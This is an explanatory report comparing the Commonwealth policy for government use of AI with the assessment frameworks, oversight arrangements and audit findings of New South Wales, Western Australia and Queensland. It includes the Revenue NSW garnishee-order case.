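# Australian state and territory rules for government use of AI, and how they compare with the Commonwealth policy

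## Which government's rules apply, and what the Commonwealth requires

Australian government agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to summarise documents, transcribe calls to the tax office, identify plant pests and check travellers at airport gates. No single set of rules covers all these uses, because each of Australia's nine governments runs its own public service and sets the rules for it. The nine are the national government (known as the Commonwealth), six states and two self-governing mainland territories. The Commonwealth runs the tax office and the department that handles visas, while the states and territories run most public hospitals, public schools and police forces.

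An agency therefore answers to its own government for its use of AI. A Western Australian agency that assesses a project under the state government's framework sends the result to the state's Office of Digital Government, and no Commonwealth body has to approve it. The governments also introduced rules at different times. New South Wales made assessment of AI projects compulsory in 2022, two years before the Commonwealth had a binding policy.

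The main document for Commonwealth bodies is now the *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) from the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which advises the Commonwealth on digital strategy, standards and investment. According to the DTA's *Implementation* (2025), all "non-corporate Commonwealth entities" must apply the policy. These are bodies that are legally part of the Commonwealth, such as the departments and the tax office. Corporate Commonwealth entities, such as the national science agency, CSIRO, have a separate legal identity. The DTA encourages them to apply the policy but does not require it.

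Agencies must follow a mandatory policy but may depart from a guideline, which is only advice. The Commonwealth policy contains both requirements and advice. For example, agencies must train all their staff in responsible AI use, but the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) only "strongly recommends" its technical standard for AI. The mandatory requirements are administrative instructions, not an Act of Parliament, so privacy, discrimination and administrative law still apply. An agency that wants AI to make a decision under an Act will generally need express authority in legislation, according to the DTA's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025).

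### Principles, assurance and risk

The Commonwealth's rules rest on Australia's AI Ethics Principles, eight voluntary principles that the Commonwealth published in 2019:

- Human, societal and environmental wellbeing: AI systems should leave people, communities and the natural world better off.
- Human-centred values: they should respect human rights, diversity and personal autonomy.
- Fairness: they should be inclusive and accessible, and should not discriminate unfairly.
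- Privacy protection and security: they should respect privacy and keep data secure.
- Reliability and safety: they should work as intended.
- Transparency and explainability: people should be able to tell when AI is affecting them significantly.
- Contestability: people whom an AI system significantly affects should have a timely way to challenge its use or its results.
- Accountability: in the wording that the Digital Transformation Agency reproduces, the people responsible for each phase of a system's life "should be identifiable and accountable", with human oversight possible.

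These principles are so general that a project team still has a lot to work out. AI assurance means checking, with documented evidence, that an AI system is lawful, works as expected and has its risks under control. In Australia, it usually begins with a self-assessment by the agency running the project.

These assessments depend on the distinction between inherent and residual risk. If an agency wants AI to draft replies to complaints, the inherent risk is the risk of wrong or unfair replies before the agency adds any safeguard. The residual risk is what remains after a safeguard is added, such as having staff check every draft before it goes out. The DTA, however, defines inherent risk as already taking account of an agency's existing standard controls, leaving out only new ones. An agency that interprets "standard" broadly could therefore arrive at a lower inherent rating, and under the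 Commonwealth policy that rating decides how much scrutiny a project gets.

### The first version of the Commonwealth policy

Version 1.1 took effect on 1 September 2024 and set fairly light requirements. Brookes's *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability* reported at the launch that agencies had 90 days to name accountable officials, the senior officers responsible for carrying out the policy in their agency and dealing with the DTA on the agency's behalf. Agencies also had to notify the DTA of new high-risk uses, which the policy defined with a matrix combining the likelihood and severity of a harm. An almost certain moderate harm counted as high-risk, and so did a severe harm that was unlikely but not rare.

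The duty most visible to the public was the transparency statement, a page on which an agency explains how it uses and oversees AI. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for AI transparency statements* required only an overview, so agencies did not have to list their individual uses of AI. Version 1.1 of the policy did not require an impact assessment for each project, and it only recommended staff training.

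The policy did not apply to the defence portfolio or the national intelligence community. Brookes noted that this left out dozens of bodies, many of them likely to use AI in high-risk ways. Version 2.0 keeps the exclusion. For the Australian Federal Police and the Department of Home Affairs, it excludes only their intelligence functions. Excluded bodies may voluntarily adopt parts of the policy where this does not compromise national security.

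### What version 2.0 added

Version 2.0 of the Commonwealth policy replaced the first version on 15 December 2025. It still requires accountable officials and transparency statements, and agencies must review their statements at least once a year. It also adds new duties, which start in stages.

The first is a strategic position on AI adoption. The *Strategy and oversight* chapter of the Digital Transformation Agency's policy requires each agency to work out how it will identify and take up opportunities to use AI, and to tell its staff. The agency can write a separate AI strategy or add to an existing one, and does not have to publish the result.

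Next, each agency needs a method for using AI responsibly. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Preparedness and operations* requires at least a process for adopting new uses, a way to inform project staff about the AI Ethics Principles, ways for staff and the public to report safety concerns, and a process for handling AI incidents. An incident is an event in which an agency's AI directly or indirectly harms people's health, property, communities or the environment, disrupts critical infrastructure, or causes a breach of human rights or other legal obligations. A governance body or senior executive must oversee the response.

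Each use of AI within the policy's scope must also have a named owner, who is answerable for assessing the use, monitoring it and updating the assessment when something material changes. Agencies must record these uses in an internal register. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability*, the register must show what each system does, who owns it, which scope criteria it met, and its inherent and residual risk ratings. Agencies send the DTA a copy every six months. The policy gives the public no right to see the register, so the transparency statement remains the main public source.

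Training, previously recommended, becomes compulsory for all staff. Agencies can use a ready-made module on AI fundamentals, adapt it or build it into existing training. The last and most demanding new duty is to assess the impact of individual uses of AI.

The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) set 15 June 2026 as the date for the first new requirement and December 2026 for the others. Agencies have longer to meet the requirements for uses that were already running.

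| Duty | Date |
|---|---|
| Accountable officials and transparency statement | Continuing from version 1.1 |
| Strategic position on AI adoption | 15 June 2026 |
| Working method for responsible use, including incidents and reporting channels | 15 December 2026 |
| Named owner for each in-scope use, and an internal register | 15 December 2026 |
| Compulsory training for all staff | 15 December 2026 |
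| Scope check for new uses, and impact assessment of those in scope | 15 December 2026 |
| Scope check and all relevant duties for existing uses not yet assessed | 30 April 2027 |

### When a use of AI is in scope

The policy applies to the "use case", meaning a specific application of AI to a specific task, and not to the software as such. The criteria are in an appendix, which the DTA publishes on the same page as the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A*. A use is in scope if any one of these is true:

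- If the AI fails, or even if it is used as planned, the harm could be more than trivial. Harm to people, organisations or the environment counts, and so does harm to rights that First Nations peoples and other cultural groups hold collectively.
- It will materially influence administrative decisions that affect any of them.
- The public may interact with the AI directly, or feel significant effects from it, without a human reviewing the output.
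- The design involves personal, sensitive or security classified information.
- The DTA has directed that the use carries elevated risk.

A system designed to handle personal information is in scope however low its risk turns out to be, although *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government*, the APS Academy's summary for public servants, describes impact assessment as something for "higher risk" uses. Recruitment, law enforcement, health and education are on a separate list of areas that call for particular care, but a use in one of them is not automatically high-risk.

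Incidental uses, such as grammar checkers and AI features in internet search, are normally out of scope. Early experimentation is also out of scope if it does not commit the agency to anything, put anyone at risk of harm or create new privacy or security risks. General-purpose assistants such as Microsoft Copilot are harder to classify because staff can use them for almost anything. An agency may treat the whole product as one use and apply the duties that fit its riskiest application, or split it into separate uses, each with its own owner and entry in the register.

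### How the impact assessment works

An agency must begin the assessment while it is designing the project and finish it before deployment. It can use the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) tool, which volunteer agencies piloted in 2024, or an internal process that covers everything in the tool and produces the same or a higher risk rating. The DTA's *Introduction* divides the tool's twelve sections into a short threshold assessment and a full one.

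In the threshold assessment, an assessing officer describes the project, the problem it is meant to solve, the people it may affect and any non-AI alternatives. For each category of risk, the officer then estimates how likely and how serious the harm would be, and uses a matrix to turn those estimates into a rating of low, medium or high. The highest rating in any category becomes the rating for the whole project. Where people disagree about a rating, the guidance is to choose the higher one.

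If every risk is low, a second official, the approving officer, can end the assessment there. If any risk is medium or high, the agency must complete the full assessment, change the project until all the risks are low, or drop it.

The full assessment covers the ethics principles in more detail. For fairness, for example, the team must state which definition it is using and how it will measure the result. The definition matters because treating similar individuals alike can conflict with producing similar outcomes across groups. For reliability, the team must explain why the data suit the purpose, say whether any of the data concern Indigenous people, and report how testing has gone. The DTA suggests setting specific acceptance criteria before testing.

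The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA)'s *AI use case impact assessment* lists further duties for projects with a high inherent risk rating. The agency must report the project to its accountable official, with the reasons for the rating, the proposed safeguards and the risks that would remain. A designated board or senior executive must govern the project. If the agency decides to deploy the system, it must notify the DTA and review the system at least every 12 months. For a medium rating, the agency need only consider whether a board or senior executive should govern the project.

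An agency cannot avoid these duties by adding safeguards later to achieve a low residual risk rating, because the duties depend on inherent risk. However, nobody outside the agency has to agree to the project. The assessing and approving officers both work for the agency, the use case owner may fill one of those roles, and consulting experts is optional. Notifying the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) gives the government an overall picture of high-risk uses, but the DTA states that notification is not meant to stop an agency from going ahead.

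### Compliance so far

As of early December 2026, most of the new duties are not due for a few days, so only agencies' handling of the older duties and the June deadline can be judged.

Early compliance with the transparency requirement was uneven. According to Information Age's *Government agencies fail AI transparency test*, 55 entities published a transparency statement by the first deadline, 28 February 2025. Critics complained that the statements were too broad to show how AI affected disability support, tax compliance or visas. Researchers at the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S) later found no statement for 30 bodies potentially within the policy's scope. That figure somewhat overstates the problem, because the DTA considers some of the 30 out of scope (Region 2026). The researchers also found published statements that did not meet the DTA's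 standard.

ADM+S's *AI Transparency in Practice* recommended an explicit list of the entities that the policy binds, a single place for all the statements, and some consequence for agencies that do not comply. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) now has a central page of links, *Australian Government AI transparency statements*, but it does not validate what agencies write. ADM+S's *Most Australian government agencies aren't transparent about how they use AI* described the original duty as "toothless" because it carried no penalty. Version 2.0 of the policy requires more reporting to the DTA but still carries no penalty.

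The statements only partly show how agencies met the June deadline for a strategic position. The Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission promised to add its position to its statement by 15 June 2026. The APS AI Tracker's *Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission*, an entry on a website that archives the statements and uses a language model to summarise changes, first recorded the promised text on 28 September. The Australian Federal Police launched its AI strategy in September, according to the APS AI Tracker's *Australian Federal Police*. Outsiders cannot confirm that either agency was on time, but this doesn't prove a breach, because an agency may set out its position in internal material well before it publishes anything.

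Agencies did not always work through the duties in the order of their deadlines. The APS AI Tracker's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission* records that by March 2026, well before the December deadline, the corporate regulator had a register, named owners, an assessment process built on the DTA's tool and compulsory training, but was still developing its AI strategy. The APS AI Tracker's *Department of Education* shows that in April the department also had a register but no finished strategy. The department's new statement no longer gave examples of how the department used AI.

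In January 2026, the Department of Social Services published a table of its progress, preserved in ANU Cybernetics' *Department of Social Services*. The department rated itself compliant on its transparency statement, accountable official and staff training. The other five items, including the register and the assessment of AI uses, were "in development". The Fair Work Ombudsman declared itself compliant with version 2.0 in a February statement archived by ANU Cybernetics, although it did not plan to formalise its AI strategy until March. Geoscience Australia wrote in May that it was still working towards version 2.0, according to the APS AI Tracker's *Geoscience Australia*. The APS AI Tracker's *Administrative Review Tribunal* records a compliance table added in June with December deadlines.

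Some gaps in agencies' statements do not breach the policy. In October 2026 the APS AI Tracker's *Australian Digital Health Agency* found no mention of a strategic position or a register in that agency's statement, which was still dated February 2025. The agency is a corporate Commonwealth entity, so the policy does not bind it.

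## How New South Wales agencies assess an AI project

The New South Wales (NSW) rules grew out of an AI strategy and an AI ethics policy that the state government released in 2020. The policy set five principles for agencies: community benefit, fairness, privacy and security, transparency, and accountability. Digital NSW, the state's digital policy office, promised in its *Strategy Overview* that AI would not make "unilateral decisions" affecting citizens or their human rights, and that people affected by an AI-informed decision could get a quick review. A committee of experts from government, industry and academia, now called the AI Review Committee, first met in April 2021 and helped develop the mandatory assessment that followed.

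### The Revenue NSW case

In November 2021 the NSW Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about state agencies, published a case study of automation at Revenue NSW, which collects unpaid fines. Revenue NSW can issue garnishee orders, which make a bank hand over money from a debtor's account without warning the debtor first. According to the Ombudsman's *Annexure A* (2021), the number of these orders rose from 6,905 in 2010–11 to more than 1.6 million in 2018–19.

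Revenue NSW enforced unpaid fines largely through two linked computer systems. One held records on the people who owed fines, and the other applied pre-programmed rules to those records to choose the next enforcement step. Every night Revenue NSW sent the major banks an electronic file naming thousands of people. Some of those who complained had no money left in their accounts, including people whose only income was welfare payments.

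Under the state's Fines Act, a commissioner or an authorised public servant "may" issue an order, but only if "satisfied" that the Act authorises enforcement against that debtor. The Ombudsman's lawyers advised that the process was unlawful between early 2016 and March 2019 because no authorised person had gone through that reasoning and decided to issue the orders.

In March 2019 Revenue NSW added a staff member who approved orders in bulk when a summary report showed green lights. The lawyers doubted that this was enough, because approving an order just because of a green light is not the same as considering it. The Ombudsman had earlier suggested that Revenue NSW get expert legal advice on its system, and later learned that it had not. In a later report, the Ombudsman found that the system had been unlawful until March 2019 and "wrong" from then until March 2022. The NSW Government acknowledged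 this when it accepted all the recommendations.

The software that selected people for garnishee orders followed fixed rules. Revenue NSW added machine learning only in September 2018, to identify and exclude vulnerable people. An assessment that applied only to AI could therefore have missed the main fault.

### The 2022 procedure

The state announced the NSW AI Assurance Framework a few weeks after the Ombudsman's report and made it mandatory from March 2022. It bound state departments and agencies but not local councils. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, agencies did not have to assess widely available commercial AI applications unless they customised them.

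For every other project, the agency had to name four separate "Responsible Officers", each with enough seniority and skill for the role. They were responsible for:

- the use of the AI's insights or decisions
- the outcomes of the project
- the technical performance of the system
- data governance.

The officers then completed a self-assessment, answering questions based on the five ethics principles. They had to do this at every stage from inception to handover, and periodically once the system was running. iTnews' *NSW gov AI projects to face new risk regime* listed three triggers for outside review, any one of which was enough:

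- The project cost more than $5 million.
- It received money from the Digital Restart Fund, the state's $2.1 billion fund for digital projects.
- Its residual risk was mid-range or higher.

The AI Review Committee carried out these reviews. It could recommend ways to reduce the risks, but its advice was not binding. An agency that rejected a recommendation only had to document its reasons.

The committee still had some influence. Brookes reports in *NSW govt to refresh AI framework* that it passed a dozen assessments of high-value or high-risk projects in its first year, all of which needed changes to pass. One of the projects was a facial-matching system that Service NSW used to speed up background checks on people who work with children.

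If a project met none of the triggers, the framework left the judgement to the agency. At a parliamentary hearing in 2024, state MP Abigail Boyd raised a police facial recognition system that, she said, officials had not tested for bias. She asked whether the police had assessed it themselves and "ticked it off" as not risky. The NSW Department of Customer Service, which was responsible for the framework, suggested in its *Answers to Questions on Notice* (2024) that she ask the police.

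### Whether New South Wales was first

Daniel Roelink of Digital NSW said in 2024 that the state had been "one of the first in the world" to release an AI assurance framework. Canada had a mandatory assessment three years before New South Wales. Its directive on automated decisions took effect on 1 April 2019 and gave federal departments a year to comply, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Federal Government's Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. FST Media's headline, *NSW integrates world-first digital and AI frameworks*, made a stronger claim than Roelink did.

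The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete an impact assessment before it puts a system into use, and to publish the results. The assessment places the system at one of four levels. From the second level up, qualified experts must review the system, and the department must publish their review or a summary. A system at the highest level also needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. The Board can therefore refuse a department's system, a power the NSW committee has never had.

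Canada's directive applies only to systems that help make administrative decisions about people or organisations, while the NSW framework also covered AI for purposes such as train maintenance. But the Canadian directive expressly includes systems that follow fixed rules, like the one behind the garnishee orders. NSW was therefore early in requiring assessments for AI in general, but not the first government to require them for AI that affects the public. iTnews' *Data and Digital Ministers agree to national AI framework* makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend, that NSW was the first Australian state to require both internal assessments and external reviews of the riskier projects.

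### The 2024 revision

In mid-2024 the state renamed its procedure the NSW AI Assessment Framework (AIAF) and made it part of the Digital Assurance Framework, which it had used since 2017 to oversee digital projects. For projects worth more than $5 million, AI risks would now be examined in the ordinary review of government technology spending. Digital NSW also classed systems using generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, as higher risk.

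The new version, the NSW Government's *The NSW AI Assessment Framework* (2024), included a check for "elevated risk". It told agencies to consider, for example, whether a system operated autonomously, triggered actions in the real world, or directly influenced administrative decisions, such as whether to issue a fine.

At the same time, the state narrowed outside review. The news site InnovationAus reported that from October 2024 only systems with high residual risk would need it. A summary on the DTA's website, Australian Government Architecture's *NSW artificial intelligence assessment framework*, gives the same threshold, with agencies referring projects whose residual risk is high or greater. A large budget was also no longer enough to require review, as the NSW Government announced that the committee would consider projects that cost more than $5 million and were also higher risk.

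The government said the revision would improve oversight. The minister, Jihad Dib, said generative AI was creating additional risks and the state's safeguards had to keep pace. Officials also wanted to judge whether AI was suitable before agencies spent money building it, and to measure agencies' compliance.

These are good reasons to add AI to the review of digital spending, but they do not explain why projects with mid-range residual risk no longer needed outside review. The revision weakened the rules for those projects. That is some cause for concern, because every assessment the committee passed in its first year had needed changes, although the projects it assessed were not typical.

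Transport for NSW's use of AI to enforce seatbelt laws, which began in July 2024, shows how an agency can apply the framework well. The project was among the first to go to the committee under the AIAF. According to the Audit Office of NSW's *Internal controls and governance 2026*, the AI only filters camera photographs for possible offences. At least three people review each potential offence before a fine goes out, and a trained Revenue NSW officer makes the final decision. Transport for NSW also identified the necessary changes to the law early, and parliament passed them in 2023. Revenue NSW had done neither when it automated garnishee orders.

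### The 2026 redesign

New South Wales introduced a redesigned AI Assessment Framework (AIAF) in January 2026. The Office for AI, a unit within Digital NSW, led the redesign with Data61, CSIRO's data and digital research arm. Agencies previously judged the level of risk themselves, but now they answer questions in an Excel workbook that calculates the rating.

Digital NSW's *NSW Artificial Intelligence Assessment Framework* (2024, since updated) applies the assessment process to all government use of AI, whether or not it is part of a formal project. Uncustomised commercial products therefore have no general exemption.

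The agency first describes the use, names a responsible officer and confirms that the right experts are involved. It then answers 16 questions on matters such as how autonomous the system is, what data it uses and what decisions it influences.

The questions cover two kinds of risk. Intrinsic risk exists whoever or whatever does the task: a wrong diagnosis can harm a patient whether it comes from a doctor or a computer. Design risk comes from the way the agency builds and runs the system. CSIRO's *Building trust in government AI* divides the two kinds into ten dimensions:

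| Kind of risk | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Purpose and domain; irreversibility of harm; affected population and its vulnerability |
| Design | Autonomy and human override; data sensitivity and processing; scope for redress and correction; stage in the system's life; control and transparency; security and operating context; how directly the system affects decisions |

The workbook processes the answers through four layers of logic:

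1. The intrinsic-risk layer picks out uses that are high-risk by default because they inherently involve health, safety or fundamental rights, or could cause irreversible harm.
2. The pattern-matching layer detects dangerous combinations, such as sensitive data in a system that gives people no means of redress.
3. The safety-net layer catches high-risk cases that the first two layers may have missed, and identifies new patterns of design risk.
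4. The scoring layer adds up a total and compares the result with those of the other layers. A mismatch can reveal an unusual case.

Combining fixed rules with a total score offsets the weaknesses of each. Fixed rules are consistent but can miss context. A total score depends on where the designers set the thresholds and, if used alone, could let several reassuring answers outweigh one serious danger.

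An agency can reduce design risk, but not intrinsic risk, by measures such as making it easy for staff to override the system. The designers focused the questions on the conditions that create risk rather than on whether an agency had used a particular safeguard. This makes it harder for an agency to lower its rating with a list of promised controls. But the agency supplies the answers, so an overly optimistic description of the project could still produce a rating that is too low.

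Along with the rating, the workbook produces a list of compulsory checks, which can include a privacy impact assessment, a human rights impact assessment or a cyber security review. An optional section draws on a bank of 349 further questions to identify more risks and suitable controls. Finally, the agency records who signed off the assessment and saves the file. It must repeat the process whenever the system's features, data, purpose or decision context changes.

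Official sources differ on the name of the top rating. In an interview with Digital NSW, Daniel Ward of the Office for AI listed only low, medium and high. Under the office's instructions for the AIAF, agencies must register "High or Critical" uses and refer them to the committee. Digital NSW's *NSW AI Operational Policy* page also refers to "high or critical risk" uses, so "critical" appears to be a separate rating above "high". Both ratings require outside review, but the committee's role is to advise.

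### How well the new tool works

CSIRO reports that the designers tested the tool's logic on more than 2,400 AI use cases. These included 20 reference cases with known risk levels, drawn from real NSW projects, examples in the European Union's AI Act and databases of AI incidents. CSIRO found that the tool "consistently surfaces high-risk cases" and matched the expected outcomes.

However, CSIRO does not give error rates. The most important is how often the tool gives a dangerous use a low or medium rating, because such a use would not go to the committee. The 20 reference cases are too few to estimate this rate reliably. Even if the tool rated 20 randomly chosen cases correctly, its error rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

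Data61 also helped build the logic that it tested, so the validation was not independent. In usability tests, agency staff found the new structure clearer and less tiring. CSIRO does not report whether two officials who assess the same project separately get the same rating, although the redesign was partly meant to fix inconsistent results.

Ward said that the old assessment took "upwards of 40 hours" and the new one takes 15 minutes. The NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework* gives a more cautious comparison, from days to less than 30 minutes. Both new figures cover only the initial assessment, whereas the old process required substantial expert input for every project. A low-risk project may save that much time, but a high-risk project still needs privacy, security and legal reviews before it goes to the committee.

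### Two worked examples

Suppose an agency plans a $1 million AI project, without money from the Digital Restart Fund, and expects mid-range residual risk. Whether the committee must review it depends on the year:

| Rules | Outside review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Yes | Mid-range residual risk was enough, whatever the cost |
| 2024 | No | Residual risk had to be high or greater |
| 2026 | It depends | The tool must rate the use high or critical |

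An agency cannot tell from a project's old residual rating whether it needs outside review under the 2026 rules, because the tool now calculates risk differently. A project that helps doctors diagnose patients needs review, since health diagnosis is one of the tool's 32 predefined critical uses. A project that sorts routine internal documents containing no personal data probably does not. The redesign has therefore restored outside review for some of the projects that lost it in 2024.

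The government gives the example of a public chatbot that helps people apply for government services. It would get a high rating because it could collect sensitive personal information and influence the advice people receive. The agency would have to complete a privacy impact assessment and cyber security and legal reviews, meet accessibility requirements, and send the project to the AI Review Committee. Under the 2022 rules, an uncustomised commercial chatbot would have been exempt. A customised one with a small budget could have avoided outside review if the agency judged that its safeguards had brought the risk below mid-range.

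### AI agents and the 2026 policy

In October 2025, Digital NSW published *AI agent usage and deployment guidance*, which covers AI agents that can plan and act to reach a goal with little or no human input. The guidance is only advice, but agencies must still use the AI Assessment Framework (AIAF) to assess programs that use agents, according to The Lismore App, a local news outlet.

The guide recommends one accountable owner for each agent. The owner should decide what the agent may do alone, what needs human approval and what only a human may do, and should make sure the agent cannot change those limits. By default, one person should own no more than three to five agents. The guide also warns that when several agents work together, they may copy one another's mistakes or accept them without question.

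Three checklists cover an agency's work on an AI agent, from the idea to full deployment. The first helps the agency decide whether the task needs an agent or whether simpler automation would do. The second covers pilots, which should start with low-risk tasks and minimal autonomy. The third lists what the agency should do before full deployment: get senior approval, update its AIAF assessment and test that staff can take over manually.

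The AIAF now operates under the NSW AI Operational Policy, which replaced the 2020 ethics policy in July 2026. Gliddon (2026) reported in *NSW govt issues AI Operational Policy* that the new policy adopts Australia's AI Ethics Principles and requires each agency to appoint an accountable official.

### What auditors found

In its 2026 report, the Audit Office examined ten agencies that use AI heavily or could gain most from it. Of the 15 projects it selected, 13 had been assessed under the framework, and the other two had started before the framework existed. Four of the 15 had no cyber risk assessment. All ten agencies kept a register of their AI uses, but four listed only uses assessed under the framework, so their registers would omit any that had not been assessed.

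The auditors want agencies to assess all AI systems that require it, including older ones, by 30 June 2027. This goes further than the transitional arrangement described in iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"*, which exempts existing systems from a new assessment if they have not changed much since their last one. The exemption does not cover systems that were never assessed.

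In 2023 and 2025, Revenue NSW produced detailed risk assessments for its use of AI and automation, but auditors found them incomplete, according to Cyber Daily's *Audit on Revenue NSW found gaps in agency's AI risk mitigation* (2025). iTnews' *Revenue NSW directed to document its AI risk* reported that the auditors told the agency to keep a current risk assessment for every automation and AI tool it uses, and to document how accurate it expects each tool to be. That instruction also covers rule-based systems like the one that issued the garnishee orders.

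## What Victoria, Queensland, Western Australia and the other governments require

Western Australia requires agencies to assess their AI projects and sends the riskier ones to an advisory board, much as New South Wales does. Queensland requires an assessment but has no such board. Victoria's AI rules cover only generative AI, so its privacy regulator has a larger role.

### Western Australia

Western Australia introduced an AI policy and a compulsory self-assessment, the AI Assurance Framework, in March 2024. The principles in the WA Government's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2024) closely follow Australia's AI Ethics Principles but add one on accuracy, which makes staff responsible for checking an AI system's inputs and outputs.

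The WA Government revised the policy in June 2025 to expressly cover the police force and all government trading enterprises, which are state-owned businesses. The state encourages, but does not require, universities and local councils to follow it. The revision also required each body to nominate an AI Accountable Officer, the state's term for an accountable official, by 19 September 2025. This executive approves every self-assessment and oversees the AI tools in use.

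From the start, Western Australia's framework covered more systems than the NSW procedure. iTnews' *WA agencies made to check AI and automated decision tools' risks* reported that agencies had to assess both existing and new systems, including commercial products and automation that follows fixed rules. A system like the one behind the Revenue NSW garnishee orders would therefore have needed an assessment. iTnews expected far more outside reviews than in New South Wales, which had reviewed only 14 projects in the first 18 months of its scheme.

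The current form, published by the WA Government (2025), does not cover trivial features such as predictive text. It also exempts some common uses, for which the state provides guidance instead. Agencies can experiment in a contained test environment without an assessment, but only if they use no personal or sensitive government information, keep the data in Australia and do not rely on the results in their work.

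For everything else, the project lead completes an online form on the project's benefits, risks and safeguards, and rates the residual risks. Once the AI Accountable Officer approves it, the Office of Digital Government adds the project to a state register. The agency must repeat the assessment after any pilot, before launch, once the system is running and before any major change.

A project goes to the WA Government AI Advisory Board, which includes experts from outside government, if any of these is true:

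- Its residual risk is mid-range or higher.
- It received money from the state's Digital Capability Fund.
- It costs more than $5 million.
- It falls into a category that the state considers high-risk.
- It stores or processes sensitive or personal data overseas.

Western Australia still requires outside review of projects with mid-range residual risk, a trigger that New South Wales dropped in 2024. The high-risk categories and the rule on overseas data add some protection, because an agency cannot avoid them by overrating its safeguards. But the Board's advice is not binding, and the WA Government allows a project to continue during the review, so an agency could launch a system before the Board has given its advice.

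Under both versions of the state's policy, AI decisions "must always be subject to human review and intervention". Agencies can still automate decisions under this rule. They must also tell people when those people are interacting with an AI system or are affected by an outcome that one has produced.

Some of these protections are now law. The main privacy provisions of the Privacy and Responsible Information Sharing Act took effect on 1 July 2026, according to CCIWA's *New privacy rules are here* (2026), a notice to businesses. The Act applies when a public body uses automation to make, or materially help make, a significant decision about someone. It would cover a tool that screens job applicants if a manager relied on the tool's recommendations.

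The WA Government's *Privacy and accountability in automated decision making* describes the Act as the first in Australia to regulate how automated decisions use personal information. The public body must assess the system for harm, bias and discrimination, and tell the person that it used automation. It must also explain how the system works if the person asks, and provide a way to request human intervention. The Act covers fixed-rule systems as well as AI, but only when they use personal information collected since 1 July 2026.

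These notices could help reveal failures that the register would miss. The WA Government's *Artificial Intelligence governance toolkit for WA public sector entities* says that the register is based on completed self-assessments, so it would not include a system that an agency never assessed. A person affected by that system should still receive a notice and could then complain.

### Queensland's policy and FAIRA

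Queensland's first AI governance policy took effect in September 2024. It applied to departments and, for matters such as risk management, to statutory bodies. The Queensland Government's *Artificial intelligence governance policy* (2024) required agencies to evaluate AI through a consistent, evidence-based process that included an ethical framework. They also had to set up governance arrangements "based on" ISO 38507, an international standard for governing organisations' use of AI. These arrangements had to include clear lines of accountability and an oversight body.

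The state provided a template for the evaluation, the Foundational artificial intelligence risk assessment (FAIRA). An agency begins with a "components analysis", which describes the system's technical parts and design, how people will interact with it and how the agency will introduce it. The "values assessment" then uses ethical principles to identify risks and possible safeguards. The agency manages those risks through its ordinary technology risk register. It may still need separate privacy, security and human rights assessments.

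The Queensland Government's *Foundational artificial intelligence risk assessment framework* (FAIRA, 2024) was labelled "Non-mandated". Queensland's AI policy required an assessment but let agencies choose a method that suited the system's complexity, so an agency could comply without using FAIRA.

In August 2026 the Queensland Government closed most of that gap by requiring agencies to prepare a FAIRA or an "agreed equivalent", although the policy does not specify who has to agree. It also loosened the wording on ISO 38507. Agencies must now set up their governance arrangements "with regard to" the standard, which suggests that they have to consider it but have more freedom to depart from it.

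The state also introduced a shorter form, FAIRA LITE, for low-risk trials. The Queensland Government's *Foundational artificial intelligence risk assessment* (2026) gives the example of a three-month, $30,000 trial of a tool that simplifies the language of government documents. The team first answers ten screening questions, such as whether the system is public-facing, affects vulnerable people or acts on decisions without human intervention. If any answer is "yes" or "maybe", the team must use the full FAIRA. An agency also needs the full version to deploy a system after a trial, even if the risk is low.

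Nobody outside the agency has to review the result. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) noted that the state had no central body to oversee AI. The 2026 policy did not create one.

### What the Queensland auditors found

The Queensland Audit Office published its report on 24 September 2025, a year after the first policy took effect. The auditors examined the policy and how the Department of Transport and Main Roads managed the ethical risks of two AI systems. They did not judge whether the systems were ethical. The Queensland Parliament's *Public Briefing—Consideration of Auditor-General Report 2* (2025) says the state had no complete register, so the office had to look for agencies where it could see AI in use.

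One of the systems uses cameras to detect drivers who are holding phones or not wearing seatbelts. Acusensus developed the cameras, and the department first deployed them in July 2021, as iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks* reported. Staff at the vendor check the photographs that the AI flags. Two people at the Queensland Revenue Office then review each remaining case before the office issues a fine.

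| Stage in 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| Assessments by the AI | 208.4 million |
| Assessments reviewed by the vendor's staff | 2.7 million |
| Potential offences reviewed by the Revenue Office | 137,000 |
| Fines issued, including some later withdrawn | 114,000 |

The number of photographs is lower than 208.4 million, because the AI can assess the same photograph for both offences.

The AI reduced the number of assessments that people had to review by 98.7%, which measures the work it saved rather than its accuracy. Only about 5% of the assessments that the vendor's staff reviewed went on to the Revenue Office, and about 83% of those led to a fine, so the human checks were essential. These figures do not measure how many offences the AI missed.

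The auditors found several good safeguards. The system crops photographs to protect privacy, the department checks the AI's results against human assessments every week, and drivers can contest a fine in court. But the department had not done the full ethical risk assessment required by state policy. It had relied mainly on privacy impact assessments, which covered only some of the ethical risks.

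The department replied that the cameras predated the policy. This explains why it had not done the assessment at the start, but not why it still hadn't done one a year after the policy took effect. It had meanwhile signed a $27.4 million contract extension with Acusensus in December 2024.

The other system was QChat, a generative AI assistant that the state's customer services department built for public servants. By June 2025 it had 18,950 users across government, including 3,020 in the transport department. The transport department had no governance arrangements for QChat and did not use the dashboard that showed how its staff were using the assistant. Few staff had taken its training course on generative AI. The department had also not carried out all the actions recommended in its own August 2024 security assessment.

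The auditors also found that the transport department had no central list of its AI systems. The customer services department, which administers the state policy, had limited knowledge of how agencies were using AI and no formal plan to evaluate the policy. Some agencies found FAIRA too complex for low-risk systems, and the guidance did not explain when or how often to use it.

The auditors still considered the policy well designed. They made seven recommendations, and the departments agreed to all of them:

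| Recommendation | Response |
|---|---|
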